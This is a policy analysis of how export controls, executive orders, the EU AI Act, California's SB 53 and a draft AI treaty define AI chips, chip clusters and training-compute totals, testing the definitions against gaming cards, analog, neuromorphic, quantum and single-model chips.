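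The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January, combines both measures. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. They now consider applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives these figures for the two chips that the bureau mentions as examples:

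| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |

The January rule didn't change the limits in entry 3A090, so both chips still need a licence. Applicants must show, among other things, that the exported chips' combined TPP is no more than half that of the same product sold in the United States. Any connection to memory chips must count towards either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so a designer can't exclude fast memory by relabelling it.

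*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. That is about right for TPP, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast, so it would generate text about 20% faster in the single-user example.

Applicants have to report the speed of a chip's links, but neither the entry nor the January rule limits that speed. Slow links seem to have been less of an obstacle than regulators assumed when they wrote the 2022 rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software written to make the most of their restricted links. Writing that software required skilled engineers, so the restriction made the training harder but didn't prevent it.

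### Other operations and software

Chips also compare numbers, sort lists and look things up in tables, but none of this adds to their TPP. That is reasonable for a rule about AI as long as AI depends on multiplication. But some experimental language models use only the weights −1, 0 and 1. To combine the inputs 3, 5 and 2 with the weights 1, −1 and 0, a chip can add 3, subtract 5 and skip the 2, without multiplying.

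A manufacturer could build a fast chip for these models with adders but no multipliers. Adding, subtracting or skipping a number gives the same result as multiplying it by 1, −1 or 0 and adding the product to the total. If two bits encode the weight, the circuit therefore computes A × B + C for every weight it accepts. The manufacturer could still claim that the chip performs no multiply-accumulates and has a TPP of zero. Regulators would do better to count these operations as multiply-accumulates, since a customer could use the chip for the regulated operation. The choice might not matter much for training yet, because developers have usually trained such models with ordinary multiplication and simplified the weights during training.

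Users of programmable logic devices decide how to connect the gates after buying them, and one company told the bureau that these chips have no inherent ability to calculate. The formula uses a theoretical peak, so an exporter has to consider the configuration with the highest TPP, even if no customer has loaded it. This matches the idea that a device is computing hardware if a competent user could start the right process in it.

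TPP also leaves out software. Training runs often achieve less than half of a chip's peak speed, and a new chip with poor programming tools may perform much worse than an H100 even if both have the same TPP. A regulator has a good reason to ignore this difference, because programmers can improve the software after the chip is exported.

### Checking the figure

The exporter of a finished chip can look up its performance, but the factory that makes the chip may not know it. Many companies design chips and pay a foundry to manufacture them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a designer may lie about a chip's performance, and contracts can bar the foundry from analysing the design file. Even with the file, performance can be hard to work out. Another company might later package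 the die into a faster product.

Under the bureau's solution, a foundry or packaging company that exports a chip made with sufficiently advanced technology has to presume that paragraph a covers the chip and that the chip is for data centres. Under the 2025 text, a datasheet or attestation from a designer on an approved or authorised list could overcome this presumption. So could a transistor count below 30 billion, confirmed by a foundry or packaging company that met certain conditions. To estimate the count, a company can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 200 mm² die has at most about 20 billion, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

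A transistor count doesn't show what a chip computes or how fast, and the bureau adopted it because manufacturers can verify it. Definitions based on components tend to go out of date, as Samuel's magnetic cores and vacuum tubes did, and the bureau planned for this. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028.)

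Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory must instead test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. Running a test program shows only that a chip is at least as fast as the speed measured. To show that it can't go faster, the laboratory would also need to know how many multipliers the chip has, how fast its clock can run, and whether a buyer could reverse any limit set by software.

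In November 2026 the bureau made the presumption harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that manufacturers now have fewer options when the designer isn't on an approved or authorised list. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally withdraws a worldwide requirement from January 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises the rule's highlights, which don't include any change to the October 2023 chip limits.

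The rule also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. It applies to those that give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, so coverage depends on what the chips are used for as well as their speed.

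### AI chips in treaty proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty that defines AI chips by their primary design purpose. The definition also includes hardware that people can repurpose for AI, and the treaty leaves a more precise definition to an annex. Including repurposable hardware stops manufacturers from escaping the definition by stating some other purpose, but it could extend the definition to almost any processor, even a laptop's. The annex would need to set a numerical threshold for how useful a repurposed chip must be for AI.

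The draft already defines a unit we could use, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing speed of one H100 SXM (a TPP of 15,840). To convert any other chip, we divide its TPP by 15,840.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 1.31 |

An H200 counts the same as an H100 even though its memory is about 43% faster. The unit is easy to add up across different chips, but it has all the same limitations as TPP.

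A 2025 report on how to verify international AI agreements says AI chips are difficult to define and defers to the US export criteria. Using those criteria would save negotiators work, but the US government wrote them to restrict what certain countries could buy while sparing as much trade as possible. Its October 2023 limits did not cover chips like the H20. Under a treaty that copied those limits, a government could build up an uncounted stock of H20s, and seven of them have a higher combined TPP than an H100.

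Proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms inside chips that would prove or enforce compliance with an agreement, leave the parties to define which chips are covered. This is understandable, since the same mechanism could go into many kinds of chip. The parties would also have to keep the definition up to date. The US government took a year to close the gap that allowed the A800, even though it could rewrite the entry without any other country's consent.

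## Where one cluster ends, and how training totals are counted

Total Processing Performance measures one chip, but developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A rule that limits whole installations has to specify which chips to add together. If a company runs 60,000 H100s in Ohio and 60,000 in Texas, connected by a fast cable, the rule has to specify whether they count as one cluster of 120,000 chips or two clusters of 60,000.

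Philosophers call this a problem of individuation, the question of what makes something one thing and not several. In their accounts of computation they mostly take a system's boundary for granted, which is why someone could redraw the boundary of the warming rock to include the sun. Chalmers comes closest to an answer, because he requires a system's parts to influence one another as the computation specifies. While the chips in Ohio and Texas train one model, the values in each place depend on those in the other, so the chips would count as parts of one computer. But inspectors need a more stable boundary, because under this requirement the chips would become two computers again when the job finished, and a laptop and a server would form one computer while a web page loaded.

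Drafters have mostly defined where a cluster ends by where the chips are, how fast the links between them are, how much space the chips fill, or who owns or uses them.

### Location and links

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, combined location with connection speed. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster report its location and total computing power. The text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, set three conditions, which applied until the Secretary wrote better ones:

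- The machines are in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connects them "transitively".
- Their theoretical maximum speed is 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its wording is still a useful model for drawing a boundary. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong together even if no cable joins A to C. This puts every machine in exactly one group, so the result doesn't depend on where counting starts. A rule based on distance alone, such as counting machines together when they are within 100 metres of each other, doesn't guarantee this, because A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. The order used the data centre as its outer limit instead, but its conditions don't specify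 whether several halls on one campus make one data centre or several.

The speed condition is somewhat ambiguous because an H100's speed depends on how many bits each number has and on whether the count includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

| How the operations are counted | H100s needed for 10²⁰ per second |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | about 25,300 |

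The order didn't specify a number format. Developers now train some models with 8-bit numbers, so a company with 60,000 H100s in one hall could have argued that it was well below the limit, while an official could have argued that it was above it.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed new wording in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal excluded speeds that rely on skipping zeros and counted a multiply-accumulate as two operations, but still left open whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit speeds. It raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that machines be in a single data centre. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

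Without the data-centre condition, the chips in Ohio and Texas would form one cluster if the cable between them were fast enough. A large cloud company may have links of more than 300 gigabits per second between many of its sites, and because connection is transitive, its whole network might then count as one cluster. The bureau's text also left it unclear whether long-distance cables count, since the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking" while the bureau's request for comments refers only to "networking".

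### Training across distant sites

The single data centre made more sense as a boundary when developers trained each large model in one place. Google has since disclosed that it trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, on chips in several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same training jobs. On a much smaller scale, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights in 2024 on chips spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the executive order's 10²⁶ threshold for reporting models.

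These cases weaken any definition that makes a shared location necessary. The executive order would have treated the Ohio and Texas sites as two clusters, each below the limit at 16-bit speeds, even while they trained one model. The order's separate provision on foreign customers of cloud companies had the same problem. Until the Secretary wrote other conditions, that provision presumed that a model could help with cyberattacks if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's definition. The presumption would not have covered a model trained half in Ohio and half in Texas, however many operations the training took in total.

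A rule could still use location as one of several ways for chips to qualify as one cluster. Chips in the same place are easy to inspect together and to connect later, so the rule could count them together even if no cable joins them yet.

### A volume of space

The Bureau of Industry and Security's export-control glossary defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. In a note, the bureau equates this volume with racks measuring 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet that cover 6,400 square feet of floor, which works out at 400 racks. The space may include gaps between racks and parts of adjacent floors.

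At their 64-bit speed, about 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops. At 32 chips to a rack they need 47 racks, far fewer than 400.

This is the same idea as performance density, with cubic feet of building in place of square millimetres of silicon. It has a similar weakness, since the same machines could qualify when packed closely together and fail when spread through a bigger hall. The volume also doesn't divide a building into separate computers, because a hall with 100,000 H100s contains a huge number of overlapping spaces that each hold enough chips. The export rule applies as soon as one such space exists, so it doesn't require a count of supercomputers, but a rule that charged a fee for each one would.

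The reliance on 64-bit and 32-bit speed reflects the scientific work that supercomputers traditionally did. When US officials revised an earlier measure of computer speed, they considered counting processors, or adding memory and link speeds to the formula. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that these alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from sellers. Officials chose 64-bit floating-point speed as the most meaningful measure, but it is a poor measure for AI. A cluster whose chips handled only 16-bit and 8-bit numbers would have no 64-bit or 32-bit speed, so it would never be a supercomputer under this definition, however large a model it could train.

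### More than 16 H100s

MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or accelerator memory. Governments would have to put all such clusters in declared facilities and let inspectors monitor them. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

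- They are physically in the same place.
- The combined bandwidth between their separate chassis (the boxes that hold the chips) is greater than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

The executive order required both a shared location and fast links. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, either is enough, and the third condition would cover sites in Ohio and Texas if they were used to train a model together over a slower cable. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. Two such servers would not be covered, because they have exactly 16 chips and the definition requires more than 16.

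The wording seems to let chips with separate owners count as one cluster. If three unrelated companies in an office tower each own one of those servers, the 24 chips are in the same place and seem to form a covered cluster, although no company has more than eight. The bandwidth condition uses a sum across chassis, so thirty universities that each had one H100 and a one-gigabit internet connection could have a combined bandwidth of 30 gigabits per second without ever having worked together. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because they chose 25 gigabits per second to exceed the speed of internet connections outside data centres.

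The phrase "any set of AI chips" is even broader. In mathematics, any objects can form a set, so 17 H100s in 17 countries would qualify on a literal reading. Putnam's construction relied on the same freedom to group unrelated things. The treaty's drafters could remove the problem by covering only networked clusters.

*Article II*, a version of the treaty on the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about superintelligence, has no memory condition. This makes a large difference for chips like the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory but calculates slowly. Under Scher and colleagues' version, 14 H20s exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s, even though their combined speed is only about two H100-equivalents. Under the website's version, it would take 108 H20s to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues added the memory condition to prevent developers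 from training large models across many small groups of chips.

The two versions also round the H100's speed differently, giving limits of 253,184 and 253,440 TPP. Sixteen H200s have a combined TPP of 253,312, so they exceed the first limit but not the second. A final treaty would need a single figure.

Scher and colleagues accept that no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips. They propose looking at a cluster's total speed instead, and monitoring the cluster if its chips "could be configured for training or running AIs". This is close to asking what a competent user could do with the hardware, and it lets drafters keep track of large installations without defining "AI chip" precisely.

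Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly for practical reasons. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Small clusters are also harder for governments to locate than big ones. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, and they say a treaty might still need to lower it to 8.

| Definition | What joins the chips | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | one data centre and links over 100 gigabits per second | about 101,000 (16-bit) |
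| 2024 proposal | links over 300 gigabits per second | about 101,000 (16-bit) |
| US export-control supercomputer | 41,600 cubic feet | about 1,500 |
| MIRI draft treaty | same place, combined links over 25 gigabits per second, or joint work | 17 |

The definitions set such different size thresholds mainly because they serve different purposes. The order was meant to collect information from companies about a few huge clusters, while the treaty is meant to ensure that every cluster that could train a dangerous model in a reasonable time is monitored.

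### Ownership, use and electricity

Ownership is easy to record, and someone has to be responsible for reporting. The executive order used possession to decide who had to report, but not which chips formed a cluster. If it had used ownership for both, a company could have halved its cluster on paper by transferring half the chips to a subsidiary. Chips in different cities that never exchanged data would also have counted as one cluster if they had the same owner.

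A definition based on use fits the user-relative accounts of computation better, because developers often train models on rented chips. However, a cloud company may rent 20,000 chips to one developer on Monday and to 500 small customers on Tuesday. If only actual joint use counted, the same chips would be a cluster on Monday but not on Tuesday. The glossary's definition of a supercomputer partly avoids this problem because it covers a "system", meaning parts that operate together to perform a function, and uses the system's theoretical speed. A rule for AI clusters could similarly count chips as one cluster if a competent operator could run one training job on all of them without installing new equipment.

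A rule can also define an installation by how much electricity it needs. The White House's July 2025 executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. An H100 takes roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100 megawatts would run about 70,000 of them. A power company can measure the load without knowing which chips are inside. But newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity, so the computing speed that 100 megawatts can support keeps rising.

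Under that order, projects that meet the definition may receive loans, grants or tax incentives (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). A company therefore has a reason to overstate how much electricity it needs, whereas under a restrictive compute rule it would have a reason to understate it.

### Counting the work instead

A threshold on the total number of operations used in training avoids most of these questions, because the rule doesn't have to define a chip, a data centre or a link. If sites in Ohio and Texas each perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train one model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ whether we call them one cluster or two.

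The EU's AI Act takes this approach. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. MIRI's treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

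Dividing a training total by a cluster's speed gives the time the cluster would need to reach it. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform 7.92 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 8-bit numbers.

| Training total | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit | Cluster at the executive order's limit |
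|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (monitored by the treaty) | 15 days | 7 days | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (banned by the treaty) | 4 years | 2 years | 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ (AI Act) | 40 years | 20 years | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ (SB 53) | 400 years | 200 years | 23 days |

All the times assume that the chips run at half their peak speed.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They limit the number of operations instead, partly because operations are relatively easy to define and measure. That is true compared with abilities, but the count can still vary a good deal with the method.

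The training total for DeepSeek's V3 depends on how it is counted. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data and then by 6, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust it. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the weights would give 6 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek also reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours. Chips running at their peak 16-bit speed for that long would perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly the EU threshold. Only the first figure approximates the operations that training actually needed, so a rule has to make clear that it means operations performed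 and not the most that the chips could have performed.

### What counts as an operation

The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation includes "assignment" as well as arithmetic. If a multiply-accumulate counted as three operations instead of two (a multiplication, an addition and the storing of the new total), V3's count would rise by half, to about 5 × 10²⁴. Engineers don't usually count this way, but a company close to the threshold would want to know whether a regulator might do so.

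The definition is less clear about whole numbers. Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* has the same wording as the Act and describes floating-point numbers as "a subset of the real numbers". The number 3 belongs to that subset, since it equals 3 × 2⁰. A lawyer could therefore argue that a chip multiplying 3 by 5 performs a floating-point operation even if its circuits handle only integers. An engineer would say that "floating-point" refers to a format that integer circuits don't use. On that reading, a developer who trained entirely with integers would have a total of zero, however many operations the training took.

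SB 53 and Executive Order 14110 avoid this gap by naming both integer and floating-point operations. Taken literally, though, their wording also includes the integer operations a chip uses for housekeeping, such as finding the next number in memory. Developers' usual estimates leave these out.

Analog arithmetic is harder to count. Some experimental chips multiply by passing electric currents through a grid of adjustable resistors. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns can multiply 256 inputs by 65,536 weights and add up the products in one physical step. A digital chip would need about 131,000 operations to do the same. If "operation" refers to what the circuits do, the analog chip has arguably performed one operation or none. We could instead count the operations a digital chip would need, much as the measure of net work saved counts the work a device saves its user.

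| Rule | Unit | Integer arithmetic | Analog arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | floating-point operations | disputable | disputable |
| Executive Order 14110, SB 53 | integer or floating-point operations | yes | disputable |
| 2024 US proposal | "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | yes | probably |
| MIRI draft treaty | "mathematical operations", with conversion to 16-bit equivalents | probably | probably |

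The "e.g." in the 2024 proposal means that other kinds of arithmetic could also count. New York's legislature used almost the same phrase in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which was later amended. Under the treaty, a developer's total is the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower the total, and a 32-bit operation could count as two.

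### Where a training run begins and ends

Developers usually train a model in stages. They pre-train it on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights according to the results. Deciding whether these stages count as one training run or several is the same kind of problem as deciding where one cluster ends.

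Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10²⁵. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model. The 2024 proposal applied to "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, so a developer could have treated the stages as two processes, each too small to report, and an official could have disagreed and counted them as one.

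The treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training and counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Without this limit, a developer could take an older model already trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations and start a new count from zero. The treaty's definition of a training run also includes large searches for good training settings if they change a model's weights.

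Computation done before the training run may also count toward the total. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the operations used to generate synthetic data, such as text that one model writes for training another. If training takes 7 × 10²⁴ operations and generating the data takes 4 × 10²⁴, the new model exceeds the EU threshold only because the data generation counts. The recital doesn't add the operations someone else used to train the older model. New York's 2025 text separately covered some models trained on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

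The threshold goes out of date even if the training total is defined exactly. Because methods have improved, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today can do more than one trained with 10²⁵ in 2023. Cheaper computing also brings more models over the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so as of April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

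## Testing the criteria on unusual and borderline hardware

Compute rules limit chips, clusters and training runs, and their drafters had digital accelerators such as the H100 in mind. But engineers also build quantum processors, chips that multiply with light or electric currents, and chips that run only one AI model. One company sells living neurons on a grid of electrodes. Gaming cards and ordinary CPUs raise a different problem, because they clearly compute and millions of people own them.

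### An assembled criterion

The following criterion is a new construction, not one that any statute or philosopher has proposed. It combines Piccinini's usability constraints, the measure of net work saved and the speed limits of export controls. A device is computing hardware for the purposes of a rule if:

1. a competent user could set its inputs and read its outputs
2. using it for the task named in the rule would save that user work, after subtracting the work of encoding and decoding
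3. its speed on that task exceeds a limit.

The first clause excludes planets and radioactive samples because nobody can set their inputs. The word "could" means that idle devices still qualify. The second clause excludes the chess-playing waterfall and the storage drive, and the third excludes pocket calculators and most laptops.

If an inspector measures speed by running the task, the third clause makes the first two almost redundant, because she can't time a multiplication without setting the inputs and reading the product. The first two clauses matter when a rule relies on a speed calculated from a description of the device, as Total Processing Performance (TPP) is, because a sufficiently contrived description could give a rock any speed.

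To test the criterion, we can take multiplying large matrices as the task and a TPP of 1,600, the lowest figure in entry 3A090, as the limit. For unconventional chips, we can count the multiply-accumulates a digital chip would need to get the same result.

### Gaming cards and CPUs

NVIDIA advertises its RTX 5090 gaming card, released in January 2025, at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Half of that figure comes from skipping zeros, so the card's TPP is 1,676 × 4, or about 6,700. That is 42% of an H100's TPP, and the card's launch price was $1,999. Thirty-eight of these cards exceed the treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents and would cost about $76,000 at that price, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The cards lack the fast links of data-centre chips, so training on them would be slower than on H100s with the same total TPP.

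A rule that exempted all CPUs would exempt some fast chips. Intel's largest server CPUs of 2024 have 128 cores, each of which can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per tick. At two billion ticks per second, that gives a TPP of about 4,200 on paper, well above the H20's 2,368.

Both devices pass the criterion, so the remaining question is whether a rule should cover them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They think intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would quickly notice a government or large company using gaming cards on a large scale, and that there are probably too few cards for anyone to stockpile enough. Criminals could still buy a few, but restricting new sales would do little about the cards people already own.

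Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more worried. They point out that cryptocurrency miners already pool their hardware, and that pooled gaming cards would be a major problem for verification if they could train a large model together. They agree that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect a big pool. The exemption is therefore fairly safe if a violation takes 10,000 H100s, but much less safe if it takes 16.

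### Reprogrammable chips

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online copy of the regulations, names reprogrammable chips in the August 2026 text of entry 3A991.p, the lighter companion to 3A090. Both entries rate a chip by its theoretical peak speed.

That peak is hard to establish because users can build multipliers from the chip's general-purpose gates. Many of these chips also contain ready-made multipliers, whose speeds are easy to add up. Suppose a chip has a million general-purpose gates and the best known multiplier uses 500, so 2,000 multipliers fit. If someone designs one that uses only 400, 2,500 fit, and the chip's peak rises by a quarter without any change to the hardware. A rule could use the best published design and update the figure when a better one appears.

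### Chips with one model built in

In early 2026, Taalas announced a chip with Meta's eight-billion-weight language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fixed in its circuits. Taalas reported that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Memory speed would limit an H100 GPU to about 420 tokens per second.

At two operations per weight, 17,000 tokens per second requires about 272 trillion operations per second. If we count these as 8-bit operations, the chip's TPP is about 2,200, a seventh of the H100's. TPP therefore greatly understates how fast the chip performs its one task.

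The chip fails the criterion if the task is multiplying any two matrices, because it can multiply only by the matrices fixed in its circuits. It passes if the task is running a language model. This seems right, since regulators writing a rule about training have little reason to cover a chip that can't change its weights, but they have good reason to cover it in a rule about the use of AI. A developer could still use the chip to generate synthetic text for training another model.

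Scher and Thiergart hope that chips useful only for running models will make agreements easier to verify. Some existing chips of this type lack the operations that training uses to adjust weights. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a capable government could perform those operations on other chips, or approximate them. Fixing the weights in the circuits restricts a chip more than leaving out a few operations does, but the owner then needs a new chip for every new model.

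### Analog and optical accelerators

In 2023 IBM reported an analog in-memory chip that stores weights in 64 grids of resistors, each with 256 × 256 elements. The chip reached 63.1 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs and outputs, which gives it a TPP of about 505.

The right bit length is unclear because a resistance isn't made of bits. If noise limits the circuit to 16 distinguishable levels of resistance, each weight carries four bits of information, and the chip's maker could argue for a TPP of about 250. A regulator could settle this by testing how many weights the chip can reliably tell apart. Entry 3A991.p lists in-memory processors and starts at 8 trillion operations per second, so it covers the chip whichever bit length is used.

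Optical accelerators multiply by changing the brightness of light. The American company Lightmatter reported one in 2025 that performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 1,050. The numbers in each block share part of their encoding, so they may not count as fully 16-bit. Either way, the device is below the limit of 1,600.

Lightmatter's device probably also falls outside entry 4A004, even though an engineer could call it an optical computer. The entry's definition of an optical computer requires directly coupled optical logic elements, and the device uses electronics to add up and store its results.

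### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of neurons, typically by placing memory next to the circuits that use it. In many, artificial neurons exchange brief signals called spikes, and the circuits do little work when no spikes arrive. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that compute thresholds don't apply to such chips, so regulators may overlook powerful systems.

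Their main evidence is a 2024 benchmark of IBM's NorthPole chip running a language model with three billion weights. The last two rows below are calculated from the reported figures, at two operations per weight for each token.

| | 16 NorthPole cards | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts processed at once | 28 | 1 |
| Tokens per second | 28,356 | 406 |
| Power (watts) | 672 | 700 |
| Tokens per joule | 42 | 0.58 |
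| Operations per second | 170 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Operations per second per device | 10.6 trillion | 2.4 trillion |

Kashif and colleagues conclude that NorthPole is about 73 times as energy-efficient as the H100. But the H100 processed only one text at a time and ran at about 0.25% of its peak speed, because it spent most of its time reading weights. If it had processed 28 texts at once, with each step taking the same time, NorthPole would have been only about 2.6 times as efficient.

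The benchmark is also weak evidence that operation counts don't apply. Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole performs roughly a hundredth as many operations as the H100 for comparable accuracy, but running the same model takes about the same number of multiplications on either device. NorthPole multiplies and adds short numbers much as a GPU does. Each of its 256 cores performs 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. At 400 million cycles per second, its TPP is about 1,680, just above the limit of 1,600, but its 800 mm² die makes its performance density too low for entry 3A090.

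Intel's Loihi 2 is a better example because it does use spikes. Kashif and colleagues report that it uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs of similar accuracy. When a spike arrives, the chip adds the connection's weight to a running total, which we can count as multiplying by 1 and adding. But the number of spikes depends on the data, so the same network can do different amounts of work for two images.

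Intel rates its Hala Point machine, which contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, at up to 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on conventional neural networks. That gives the whole machine a TPP of 160,000, or about ten H100-equivalents, and each chip a TPP of about 140. Loihi 2 can also adjust its own connections, so it comes closer than any GPU to being a "neural computer" under entry 4A004.

Kashif and colleagues propose that chipmakers publish how much energy their chips use per output on a standard task. The figure would help buyers compare chips, but it can't replace a limit on speed, because a more efficient chip would have a lower figure even though its owner could do more with the same electricity.

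Their other proposal is more useful for inspectors. Some neuromorphic chips can keep learning while in use, so a developer might never reach a final training total. Many can flag each connection whose weight changes, so an inspector could calculate the share of weights that changed over a given period. If 2,000 of a million weights changed in an hour, the share would be 0.2%. A sudden rise would suggest that the chip had started learning or that somebody had tampered with it.

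### Quantum processors

Rating a quantum processor by the number of operations a digital chip would need to simulate it gives absurd results. An ordinary computer that simulates 50 qubits by brute force must update 2⁵⁰ numbers, about 10¹⁵, at each step. A 50-qubit processor that performed a million steps per second would therefore count as making about 10²¹ updates per second, ten times the cluster limit in Executive Order 14110, even though its user could read only 50 bits at the end of a run.

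Naming the task removes the problem. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the user would first have to load about 34 million numbers, and current quantum processors would take far longer than a laptop to do the whole job. They save no work on this task, so they fail the second clause. A rule about code-breaking would name a different task, and quantum processors might then pass.

US officials have avoided measuring quantum computing in ordinary operations. A September 2024 rule in the Federal Register gives quantum items their own entries. One entry, 4A906, sets limits on quantum computers by number of working qubits and error rates.

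### Neurons, brains and unpowered accelerators

In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish could play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons, and a computer turned the neurons' activity into movements of the paddle. In 2025 the company launched a commercial system based on this work.

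A user can set the inputs and read the outputs, but it is hard to say which function the neurons compute, because their responses change as they learn and differ from one culture to another. On the theory of Horsman and colleagues, a user also needs a well-tested theory of the device, and nobody can yet predict a culture's responses in detail. The criterion can be applied without resolving this. An ordinary program can play Pong by comparing the heights of the ball and the paddle, which takes about one operation per move. The electronics that read the neurons do far more computation than that, so using the neurons doesn't save any.

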